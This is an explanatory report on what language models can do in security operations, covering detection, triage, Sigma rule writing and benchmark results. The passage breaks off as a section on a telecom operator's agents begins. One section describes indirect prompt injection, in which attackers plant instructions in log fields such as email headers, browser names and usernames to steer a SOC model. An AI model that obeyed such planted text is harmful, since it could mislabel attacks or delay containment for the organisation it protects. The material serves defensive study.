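# What language models can and cannot do in automated security response: detection, interpretation, planning and execution

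## How automated security response works and where language models fit

Automated security response is the use of software to detect attacks on an organisation's computer systems, work out what happened, choose a response and carry it out. This work usually belongs to a security operations centre (SOC), a team that uses specialised tools to monitor those systems continuously. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the usual division of labour, in which junior analysts sort incoming alerts, more experienced analysts investigate the serious cases, and the most experienced handle major incidents and search for attackers that no alert has revealed.

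Automated security response has four layers. Detection means noticing that something may be wrong, interpretation means working out what happened, planning means choosing a response, and execution means carrying it out. Habibzadeh and colleagues use a coarser scheme of detection, analysis and response. Separating planning from execution is useful here because an organisation may want a language model's suggestion without letting the model act on it.

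### One incident, four layers

The following example is an invented incident at a mid-sized company. At 9:02 on a Tuesday, an employee in finance opens an email that appears to come from the IT help desk, follows its link to a copy of the company's login page and types her password. At 9:40 the attacker logs in from abroad with her password. By 10:15 the attacker has used her account to connect to a file server, and at 10:30 the attacker starts copying customer records to a machine outside the company.

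Each step leaves traces. The mail system records the sender, the subject line and the link. The login service records the time, the network address and the browser. The file server records a remote connection, and the firewall records how much data left and where it went. Such records make up the company's telemetry, and nearly all of them describe ordinary activity. The NIST guidance *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the US standards institute, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login attempt. An incident is an occurrence that endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or security policy. Detection means searching a very large number of events for signs of incidents.

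The main tool for collecting telemetry, making it searchable and raising alerts is a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) makes clear that setting one up takes work. One product may label a field "src_ip" where another uses "sourceAddress", and clocks may be set to different time zones. If the SIEM receives logs from only 10 of 12 servers, neither a human analyst nor a language model relying only on the SIEM can see what happens on the other two.

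A detection rule is a pattern that raises an alert when telemetry matches it, such as "an account logs in from a country it has never used before". SIEM products have different query languages, so many teams write rules in Sigma, a common text format that software can translate for each product. In the invented incident, the login rule matches at 9:40, and a second rule, for unusually large outbound transfers, matches at 10:35. The detection layer has now produced two alerts, which nothing has connected yet.

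Interpretation turns those alerts and the telemetry around them into an account of what happened. It starts with alert triage, which means deciding whether an alert reflects a real attack and how urgent it is. The employee could just be travelling, for example. An analyst who finds the email and the connection to the file server can then put the steps in order. Nelson and colleagues recommend establishing the sequence of events, the machines involved in each and the root cause. They also recommend looking for signs of the attacker on machines that nobody yet suspects, since the attack may otherwise continue there unnoticed.

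Analysts often label an attacker's steps using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour published by MITRE. MITRE defines a "tactic" as the attacker's reason for performing an action, such as getting into a network. The current version, dated October 13 in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 15 tactics for company networks and 227 techniques for achieving them.

Planning turns the account of the incident into a set of actions. Most incidents call for containment, stopping the attack from spreading by isolating a machine, blocking a domain or resetting an account. These options have different drawbacks. Resetting the employee's password stops new logins but may leave the attacker's existing connection to the file server open. Isolating the file server stops the copying but also stops everyone in the finance department from working. Nelson and colleagues describe another trade-off, between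 restoring normal operations quickly and watching the attacker for longer to learn more. They warn that deliberate delay is dangerous because the attacker may use the time to reach other systems.

Execution carries out the plan by changing live systems, ideally with a record of each change. Even a good plan can fail at this stage if someone isolates the wrong server, or if a command returns an error that nobody reads.

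### What fixed scripts already automate

Organisations automated parts of this process well before language models arrived. Detection rules run without human help, and so do playbooks, which are fixed scripts that set out the response to each kind of alert. The software that runs playbooks is called SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A playbook for the 9:40 alert might end the account's open sessions, force a password change and open a ticket for an analyst, all within seconds. It would be fairly easy to test because it would work the same way every time.

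A playbook covers only the situations its author foresaw. If the attacker had logged in through a rented server in the employee's own country, the rule on foreign logins would not have matched and the playbook would not have run. If the employee really had been travelling, the playbook would have locked her out. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can flag normal behaviour as an incident and disrupt services by isolating the systems involved. It considers SOAR platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced security team, and stresses that the platforms do not replace human responders.

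### What language models and agents add

Much of the work that rules and playbooks leave undone is reading and writing. A language model can take an email, a login record and a firewall log, each in its own format, and relate them in one answer. It can turn a plain English question into a query in the SIEM's language, or explain an alert to an analyst who has never seen that kind before. Researchers have tried models on most of a SOC's tasks. *AI-Augmented SOC* (2025), a survey of this work, covers log summaries, alert triage, threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), ticket handling, incident response, report writing, keeping track of an organisation's machines and managing software vulnerabilities. Habibzadeh and colleagues add detecting anomalies in logs and repairing vulnerable code.

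A model on its own works only with the text that someone gives it. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, lists the consequences for security work. The model cannot look up a log entry to check a claim, and it cannot use information from an earlier request unless someone supplies it again. It sometimes produces fluent but false statements, and a small change in a question's wording can change the answer considerably.

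An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It reasons about the task, chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result, updates its plan and repeats. Given the 9:40 alert, an agent might consider a stolen password as one explanation and query the mail system for links the employee recently received. After finding the false login page, it might query every machine her account has accessed since 9:02, which would lead it to the file server. Because an agent chooses each step based on the previous result, rather than following steps that a playbook's author fixed in advance, it might handle incidents that nobody foresaw.

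The loop also lets errors build on one another. Vinay describes how a mistaken early hypothesis leads an agent to write a poor query, whose results then mislead it further. If the agent in the example decides at the start that the employee is travelling, it may search only for her hotel booking and never check the file server. Developers can restrict an agent to a short list of tools with fixed input formats, and log every call. An agent with no tool for changing the firewall cannot switch it off, but a fixed input format does not stop an agent from querying the wrong day.

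A security system can advise or act, whether or not it is an agent. An advisory system produces a label, a summary or a recommendation, and a person decides what to do with it. An acting system makes changes itself, such as disabling an account or isolating a server. An agent that can only search logs is still advisory. Some systems are in between, with the model preparing an action and a person approving it. The same model can fill any of these roles, depending on its permissions. If it wrongly identifies the file server as compromised, the mistake wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time in an advisory system but takes the finance department offline in a system that isolates the server itself.

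### Measuring detection and triage

Detection and triage both come down to flagging some items and leaving others alone, so a handful of counts describes the results. Suppose that a system examines 1,000 alerts, of which 100 reflect real attacks (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
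| Harmless items | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of real attacks the system flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real attacks: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%.

Analysts see the effect of precision as they work through the flagged items. Here more than one in three is harmless, and precision would be even lower if attacks were rarer and the two rates stayed the same. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, too many false positives cause "alert fatigue", in which analysts miss real incidents or respond late. False negatives are risky, it says, because teams come to rely on the alerts and may not look for what the system has missed.

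The true positive rate also depends on what counts as one item. Copying the customer records might produce a thousand log lines. A system that flags one of them has arguably found the incident, but its true positive rate per line is 0.1%.

### Why text in the data can steer a model

A language model that reads telemetry is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, while detection rules are not. In this attack, someone steers the model through text planted in the data it reads, rather than through its user's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept.

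Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which tell the database engine to treat a value as data whatever it contains. Language models offer no equivalent, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The developer's instructions, the analyst's question and the log lines all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. David C thinks prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

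Developers label parts of the sequence, for example as a user's message or a tool's output, and train models to give these parts different authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models internally distinguish text by these labels. They put identical passages of web text under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise each label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The classifiers gave text in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning, both when it was labelled correctly and when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as a user's message. Style also outweighed the label in other models when text that sounded like a user was labelled as tool output, as an instruction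 hidden in a log would be.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) accordingly treats separators, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that fall short of a hard security boundary. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and prove a limit. Suppose that a defence tries to tell from the model's internal representation of a text whether the text came from a trusted source, and that trusted and untrusted texts are equally common. The lowest error rate that any such defence can reach is

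½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two kinds of text have identically distributed representations) to 1 (their representations never overlap). The error is zero only if TV is 1. At the model's input this is impossible, because a word such as "you" has the same representation whoever wrote it. For the deeper layers, where context changes the representation, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. Their result rules out a guarantee of perfect prevention inside such a model. It leaves room for defences that make attacks rarer, and it does not apply where a separate program outside the model decides which actions to allow.

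Security data is an especially awkward case, because attackers write so much of it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, list fields that an outsider can fill with text of their choosing:

- the web addresses that they request, and the contents of the requests
- the browser name that their software reports
- the domain names that they look up
- email headers
- the usernames that they try when logging in

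An attacker who plants text in a web page or document has to hope that the victim's model will retrieve it. A SOC deliberately logs hostile traffic and has the model analyze it, so it delivers the planted text to the model itself. The attacker in the invented incident chose the email's subject line and the browser name at the 9:40 login. The company's own equipment supplied the login time and the volume of data that left, so those fields are much harder to use for planting instructions.

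Even a model that only gives advice can delay containment with a misleading label or summary, as Pandey and Bhujang point out. A system that can act could do more damage. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker who steers the model can do whatever its tools can do, and to limit those tools with safeguards that do not depend on a language model. This applies least privilege, the principle of giving a person or program only the permissions its task needs. He also passes on a rule of thumb that while a model processes text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party. The rule suits an assistant that sorts email, but it is much harder to follow in a SOC, where the text comes from the attacker and the task may be to shut down a server.

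## Finding attacks in system logs: AuditBench

The most direct way to use a language model for detection is to give it a computer's logs and ask whether they show an attack. In June 2026, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues at the University of Chicago, the University of California, Berkeley, and Google published *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, which tests how well five models do this. Their set of test cases is called AuditBench, after the audit logs it contains. An audit log is an operating system's detailed record of what each program does, such as reading a file, starting another program or opening a network connection.

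AuditBench has 51 scenarios, each covering between 4 seconds and 36 minutes of logs. The researchers assume that an analyst already has an alert or some other pointer, so the models read a limited set of log lines rather than everything a company records. All five models tested date from 2025 and are older than those on sale in December 2026. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the largest at the time, while GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick are smaller.

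### The four tasks and the data

The classification task is alert triage, using the logs around each alert. The other three tasks ask the model to find a particular step of an attack:

- Persistence is anything that lets an attacker keep access to a machine, such as a new user account or a program that runs every day. The model must name the technique and give the time at which the attacker set it up.
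- Lateral movement is going from one machine to another, as the attacker in the invented incident did by connecting to the file server. The model must give the time of the outgoing connection and identify the target machine.
- Exfiltration is moving data off the system without permission. The model must name the stolen file and give the time.

The researchers made 25 of the scenarios themselves on virtual machines, with five attacks for each task and five scenarios of harmless activity. In one attack they encrypted files and deleted the originals, and in another they copied data to a USB drive. In the harmless scenarios a user read email, wrote Python programs or played Sudoku. Nobody else used the machines during the recordings, so these logs probably contain less background activity than those of a real office.

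The other 26 scenarios come from OpTC, a very large public collection of system logs from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Sixteen contain attacks and ten are harmless. Five of the harmless ones are random minutes from machines that no attacker touched. The other five contain the logs around false alarms from Velox, an intrusion detector that does not use a language model, so they test whether a model can recognise harmless activity that another detector mistook for an attack.

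### From log lines to a score

One three-minute scenario produced 1,782,760 lines of raw audit logs. To shorten their own logs, the researchers used a tool called SPADE to convert them into an "edge" form, in which each line links a subject, an action and an object. For example, a line might record that a certain program connected to a certain network address at 10:15. The lines are called edges because the logs can be drawn as a graph, with programs, files and connections as points and each action as an edge between two of them. The conversion removes a lot of repetition and reduced that scenario to 3,189 lines. The tests on raw logs cover only the Linux scenarios, because OpTC is available only in a form that converts easily to edges and the raw Windows logs were too long to use.

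Even the compact form often exceeds a model's context window, the amount of text it can read in one request. Anand and colleagues assumed a window of 128,000 tokens and cut the logs into consecutive chunks of 400 edge lines or 1,000 raw lines. The model reads each chunk separately with the same instructions, and a program then pools its answers. An attack that spans two chunks may therefore look harmless in both.

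The researchers wrote two versions of the prompt for each task. The first described the task, the data and the output format, and asked for an explanation. They then studied false alarms in two of their own scenarios per task and revised the prompt to describe the attacker's behaviour more precisely and, for exfiltration, to have the model ignore temporary files. The revised prompt also asks for evidence on both sides before a verdict of low, medium or high suspicion. Only "high" counts as flagging an attack. The results below use this second version. Because the researchers refined it on some of their own scenarios, the scores on those scenarios may be slightly inflated, and OpTC is the fairer test.

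In the classification task, a model gets credit for detecting an attack if it flags any chunk of the scenario, even one in which nothing malicious happens. In a harmless scenario, every flagged chunk counts as a separate false positive. For the other three tasks, a program compares the model's answers with the known times, files and machines, and divides the number of false positives by the number of log lines. This makes the false positive rates look tiny, so the plain counts are easier to interpret. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised 22 false alarms about exfiltration on OpTC, but its false positive rate is 0.04% because the scenarios contain 59,948 lines.

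### What the models caught on OpTC

Each cell in this table gives the number of attacks found, followed by the number of false alarms.

| Model | Classification (5 attacks, 145 harmless chunks) | Lateral movement (19) | Persistence (4) | Exfiltration (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5; 12 | 1; 3 | 3; 3 | 2; 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5; 12 | 3; 12 | 3; 7 | 2; 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5; 116 | 6; 33 | 4; 34 | 2; 22 |
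| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5; 115 | 7; 30 | 3; 22 | 2; 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5; 24 | 1; 15 | 2; 18 | 2; 4 |

Every model caught all five attacks in the classification task, but GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 145 harmless chunks (8.28%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 116 (80%). The five attack scenarios have between three and seven chunks each, so a program that flagged chunks at random would have about a 99% chance of catching all five at Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate and about a 0.5% chance at GPT-5's. GPT-5's result is therefore much better evidence than Gemini 2.5 Pro's that the model can tell attacks from ordinary activity.

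Lateral movement was the hardest task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 cases and raised 30 false alarms. Most of these attacks use Windows's built-in remote management tools, which may be why they are hard to distinguish from an administrator's work.

The models did best at detecting exfiltration. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each found both cases in OpTC without a false alarm. In the researchers' own scenarios, GPT-5 found all five cases but raised three false alarms.

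These samples are very small. A model that caught only half of all exfiltrations would still catch two out of two a quarter of the time. The 145 harmless chunks come from just ten stretches of activity, none longer than a minute. A perfect score on so few samples may not hold on other data. Llama 4 Maverick caught all five classification attacks and wrongly flagged none of 21 harmless chunks in the researchers' own scenarios, but it wrongly flagged 24 of the 145 harmless chunks from OpTC.

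### Why a low false positive rate can still be too high

An 8.28% false positive rate may sound tolerable. Whether it is depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are real attacks. Suppose that one item in 10,000 is an attack, and that a detector catches every attack but also flags 8.28% of harmless items. Among 10,000 items, it flags the one attack and 9,999 × 0.0828 ≈ 828 harmless items. Its precision is

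1 / (1 + 828) ≈ 0.12%.

An analyst would have to review about 828 false alarms for each real attack. For half of the flagged items to be real attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. AuditBench is far too small to show that a model has reached that level. A model that flags 2% of harmless chunks on average would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 145 in the benchmark.

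This is only an illustration, because the base rate is invented, a chunk is 400 lines of log rather than an alert, and half of the harmless OpTC scenarios were included because another detector misclassified them. The base rate would be much higher if a team had the model examine only alerts raised by other software. If one alert in ten were real, the same detector would have a precision of about 57%. False alarms do more harm when a system acts on them without asking anyone, as the later section on OpenSec shows.

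### Odd names and convincing explanations

Anand and colleagues examined the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models raised, to find out what caused them. In 18 of them, the models' reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One harmless machine had a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which Gemini 2.5 Pro described as "the most damning evidence". On another, GPT-5 mini took files with "login_keys" and "popup_keys" in their names as signs of password theft. In 17 of the 19, the models also cited the order of events, such as one program starting another, and sometimes a lot of activity in a short time.

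Someone who works at the company might know what the "clear_logs" task is for, but the model has only the log. Some of these cases are hard for anyone to judge without such knowledge. The researchers considered four of the 19 ambiguous, including one in which somebody disabled system integrity checks. They kept DARPA's "benign" label for all four.

Attackers can choose their own file names, so an ordinary name might help them avoid suspicion. AuditBench does not measure how well this would work, because none of its attackers deliberately try to evade a language model.

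Most mistakes were not shared across models, and 350 distinct false alarms each came from only one or two models. AuditBench suggests combining several models but does not test this. Requiring models to agree before raising an alert could remove many of these errors, but it would probably also discard some real attacks that only one model finds.

When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation was usually good. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each explanation from 1 to 5 against a description of the real attack. The averages were 3.79 for classification, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement. Two of the researchers also rated 30 explanations, and Gemini's scores were within one point of theirs 93% of the time.

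These scores cover only correct detections. The models also gave detailed reasons for their false alarms, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that an alarm is real.

### Larger models were not always better

Anand and colleagues compared models using the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and precision in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

It runs from 0 to 1. GPT-5's score for classification on OpTC, for example, is 10 / (10 + 12 + 0) ≈ 0.45.

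On the researchers' own scenarios in edge form, the best small model scored higher than the best large one at classification (1.00 against 0.77), lateral movement (0.62 against 0.45) and persistence (0.80 against 0.57). The best large model scored higher at exfiltration (0.77 against 0.56). On OpTC, the two groups tied on two tasks and each scored higher on one. The comparison slightly favours the small models because it takes the best of three small models but the best of only two large ones. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a more expensive model will be better at this work.

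The log format also mattered, and the better format depended on the model. Llama 4 Maverick did better with the edge form on every task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs as with the edge form on every task. With raw logs, Gemini found all five persistence attacks and raised no false alarms, but with the edge form it found four and raised eight false alarms.

The second prompt usually helped, mainly by reducing false alarms. It raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score for exfiltration in edge form from 0.12 to 0.62, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score for classification from 0.22 to 0.13. A ranking of models based on one prompt and log format could easily change with another, so AuditBench advises against using its benchmark for simple head-to-head comparisons.

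### Newer models on noisier logs

Some of the same problems appear with newer models. *HIDBench* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in May 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The logs came from two other DARPA exercises and a smaller simulated collection. In some of the DARPA data, only about 0.004% of events were malicious.

In their method, the model first picks out the most suspicious events. A program then adds the files, processes and connections linked to those events. The model uses this material to describe the attack and list the items involved. The researchers run the model several times and take a majority vote.

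Results depended heavily on how noisy the logs were. Between the earlier exercise and the later one, which had noisier logs and less obvious attacks, the models' average precision fell from 0.839 to 0.237 on the CADETS dataset and from 0.781 to 0.071 on THEIA. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most cautious models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also flagged too much in AuditBench, wrongly flagged 4.52% of harmless items in one of the simulated datasets.

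Older kinds of detector also perform poorly on these logs. Velox's average precision fell from 0.85 on the earlier exercise to 0.12 on the later one. Velox can be compared only roughly with the language models, because it first learns what normal activity looks like on the same machines and they do not.

Sun and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to triage and investigation than to being the main detector. Their test may even be too easy in one respect, because they used the official account of each attack to decide which logs to include, adding an equally long stretch before and after it. A defender who does not yet know about an attack cannot narrow down the logs this way.

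### Hunting without an alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, April 2026) is the best 2026 test of threat hunting, in which the search starts without an alert. It tested five models as agents. A simulator takes recordings of real attack techniques, changes the times and names in them, and puts them into a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. Without any guiding questions, the agent writes SQL queries to search the database and submits the exact times of the events it considers malicious. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that each agent receives a threat briefing and may make up to 50 queries.

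The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged only 3.8% of malicious events on average. No model found every malicious event in any run. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the malicious events for every ATT&CK tactic. Claude Opus 4.6 reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reached it for none.

The 3.8% figure is a rate per event, so it does not mean that Claude Opus 4.6 missed 96% of attacks. The model found at least half of the events for five tactics, so a few tactics that produce very many events probably pull the average down. Simbian, which made the benchmark, sells AI agents for security operations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models are not enough. Even so, the result gives little support for letting these models search for attacks unsupervised.

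Agents do far better when someone tells them what to look for. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested newer models in July 2026 on 31 questions about two attacks on a fictional company. The agents searched the company's telemetry in Splunk, a widely used SIEM. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1% and Claude Fable 5 88.4%.

The higher scores do not show that models solved threat hunting between April and July. The agent received context from earlier questions for 23 of the 31 questions, and it got a hint after a wrong answer if one was available. The questions and answers have also been public for years. When Kassianik and colleagues took away the tools, some models could still answer many of the questions, perhaps because the answers were in their training data.

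Results were more mixed in a test that gave models less guidance. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, copies of the disks of ten compromised computers, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert. Average detection scores were 75.4% for items such as malicious files and processes, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, which let an attacker return after a clean-up.

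### The cost of reading every log

Having a model read everything would also be very expensive. In the five random minutes that Anand and colleagues took from OpTC, a single machine produced an average of about 6,800 edge lines a minute, which makes 17 chunks, or roughly 2 million tokens. That comes to 2 to 3 billion tokens a day, which would cost more than $2,000 per machine at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. If GPT-5's false positive rate of 8.28% held, the machine would also produce about 2,000 false alarms a day.

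A larger context window lets a model read the logs in fewer requests, but it must still read the same amount of text. Larger chunks also have mixed effects on accuracy. When the researchers increased the chunk size from 400 lines to 1,600 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, its false alarms about lateral movement fell from 12 to 2 and it still found all five attacks, but it found only two exfiltrations instead of five. The researchers describe performance as fairly stable across chunk sizes, though five attacks per task are too few to be sure.

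Practical systems therefore choose what the model reads. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that Microsoft has deployed to tens of thousands of customers. The agent starts from incidents that other software has identified and prioritised. A language model chooses which tables of telemetry to search, and the system summarises repetitive events before the model sees them. The agent then looks for related users, machines and addresses and repeats the search once. It uses the resulting timeline to form possible explanations, looks for evidence for and against them, and raises a new alert if it finds malicious activity that the original alerts missed.

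The median investigation takes 28 minutes and costs $2.04 in tokens. Freitas and Gharib report that an organisation can have up to 232 incidents a day, so investigating all of them would cost around $470. The agent raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. Over 120 days, customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% of them correct.

This precision is much higher than the raw-log tests would suggest, but it is based only on customers who chose to give feedback, and it does not measure how many attacks the agent missed. The agent also relies on something else to detect the incident first. Checking every event with a language model would cost too much, so an organisation still needs something much cheaper, such as detection rules, which a model can help to write.

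## Writing detection rules: Sigma-Hunter and a telecom operator's agents

A language model can study an attack once and write a detection rule for it, which a SIEM then applies to every event with very little computation, so the model doesn't have to read them all. Perhaps the biggest advantage is that a team can test a rule before relying on it. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro reports of what Windows programs did in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files. When the model judged 1,000 reports directly, half of them from malware, it caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. The researchers then had it write rules based on 4,307 malware samples. Of 13,998 rules, they kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the sample they came from and matched none of 7,006 harmless programs. On samples from the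 following 12 months, these rules caught an average of 94.2% of malware and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless programs.

Testing helps because a model that reads one report at a time cannot count how common a behaviour is. Gemini considered one harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule, the rule matched 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs.

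The malware dates from 2019 and 2020, so Gemini may have seen some of it in training. However, rules written from 2026 malware caught 93.9% of 589 other samples from that year, so memorisation probably does not explain the result.

### The parts of a Sigma rule

This simplified Sigma rule detects someone using curl, a common program for transferring data, to read a file on the same computer:

```yaml
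title: Curl reads a local file
logsource:
    product: windows
    category: process_creation
detection:
    program:
        Image|endswith: '\curl.exe'
    argument:
        CommandLine|contains: 'file:///'
    condition: program and argument
falsepositives:
    - Scripts written by administrators
level: medium
```

The "logsource" block names the telemetry that the rule needs, in this case the records Windows makes when a program starts. In the "detection" block, the "program" pattern matches if the program's path ends in "\curl.exe", and the "argument" pattern matches if the command contains "file:///", which begins the address of a local file. The condition requires both patterns to match. The last two fields list harmless activity that might trigger the rule and give the severity of an alert.

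A rule can be well formed and still be bad. If someone removed the "program" pattern and adjusted the condition, the rule would still run, but it could raise an alert when a browser opens a saved web page. A rule can also be too narrow. An attacker could evade this one by renaming curl.exe. Software can check a rule's format instantly, but testing whether it catches the attack without many false alarms requires running it on records of both attacks and ordinary activity.

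### Training a small model to write rules

Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) trained two small models to write Sigma rules. The US Navy supported the work, which was published in October as *Sigma-Hunter*. The models run locally, so analysts can use them on networks without internet access.

The training data came from 3,635 rules in SigmaHQ, a public collection. A program used templates to turn them into 7,663 examples of tasks such as writing a rule, explaining one or listing harmless activity that might trigger it. The researchers assigned each source rule to training, validation or testing before creating the examples, so no rule appeared in more than one group. Close variants of a rule may still have ended up in different groups.

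They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Phi-4 on the training examples using LoRA, a method that leaves the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. For Mistral, the additional parameters were 0.575% of the total.

Each model had to write 188 rules it had not seen in training. The prompts supplied a description of the behaviour, the log source, the field names, some field values and the condition. The task was therefore closer to assembling a rule from an analyst's notes than to working out how to detect an attack described in a threat report.

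All scores in this table are out of 10. A rule gets two syntax points for each of the five required elements it contains. For the other scores, gpt-oss-20b compared each rule with the human-written original. Selectivity is how well a rule avoids matching unrelated activity.

| Model | Syntax | Detection logic | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter-Mistral | 9.29 | 8.04 | 7.95 | 8.17 |
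| Sigma-Hunter-Phi4 | 8.17 | 8.01 | 7.90 | 8.03 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.45 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 6.96 | 7.36 |
| Phi-4, not fine-tuned | 7.89 | 6.20 | 6.28 | 6.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.64 | 3.83 | 4.69 | 5.28 |
| Mistral, not fine-tuned | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.17 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.83 |

Fine-tuning raised Mistral's overall score from 4.61 to 8.17, although the fine-tuned model's lead over gpt-oss-20b is small. A model can score much higher for syntax than for quality. Gemma 3 4B, for example, scored 7.64 for syntax but only 3.83 for detection logic. On the original version of the curl rule, gpt-oss-20b left out the requirement that the program be curl. Its rule got full marks for syntax but 4 for selectivity.

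These scores are weak evidence that the rules would work in practice. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the models compared. It scored rules against SigmaHQ originals, which may have favoured models trained on that collection. Most importantly, the researchers did not run any rules on telemetry, so the selectivity score is one model's assessment of false alarms rather than a count of them.

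Davaslioglu and Kompella intend Sigma-Hunter to produce draft rules. Before a rule goes live, an analyst should check that the organisation records the telemetry the rule needs and that the rule's field names match those in the SIEM. The analyst should then run the rule on historical data and add exceptions for harmless activity. Finally, the rule should go through the same kind of review as a software change.

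### Running the rules on real data

Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft did run model-written rules on telemetry. For *CTI-REALM*, they attacked their own test systems and collected the logs. They then gave agents a library of threat reports and had them write rules for 50 detection tasks. The agents could search the logs and revise their queries before submitting a rule.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.637 out of 1, the highest of the 16 model configurations tested in March 2026. The quality of the final rule accounts for 65% of the score, and intermediate steps, such as finding the right report, account for the rest. The average across all models was 0.585 for attacks on Linux machines but 0.282 for attacks on cloud services, where a rule often has to connect several kinds of log. Newer models may do better, but these results suggest that writing a good rule from a report is much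 harder than the Sigma-Hunter test implies.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares human-written rules with rules written by an agent from Sublime Security, the email security company where the researchers work. For each of 11 human-written rules, they hid the rule from the agent, gave it one malicious email that the rule would catch, and asked it to write a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails.

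The human rules flagged malicious emails 3,345 times and harmless ones 66 times, while the agent's rules flagged malicious emails 740 times and harmless ones 16 times. An email flagged by several rules counts once for each. Precision was about 98% for both, but the agent's rules made less than a quarter as many correct detections. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent because it started from a single email, whereas the people who wrote the human rules knew about many similar attacks. Each of the agent's rules cost between $1.51 and $5.13 to write, far less than having a model read one machine's logs for a day.

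Some researchers give the model less freedom. In *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026), the model writes a structured description of an attack, and a conventional program turns it into a rule for network traffic. These rules caught 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms. The best system in which a model wrote the rules directly caught 72.7%, with a 5.3% false positive rate. The test used the same attack recordings from which the rules were made, so it does not show how well they would catch variants.

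### Five agents in a 5G core

In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (July 2026), Willem Berroubache describes a system for protecting a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that connects phones and routes their traffic. The article does not name the operator, but Berroubache is lead security architect at Orange Innovation, part of the French telecom company Orange. He described what appears to be the same system a month earlier in *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI*, a post for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF).

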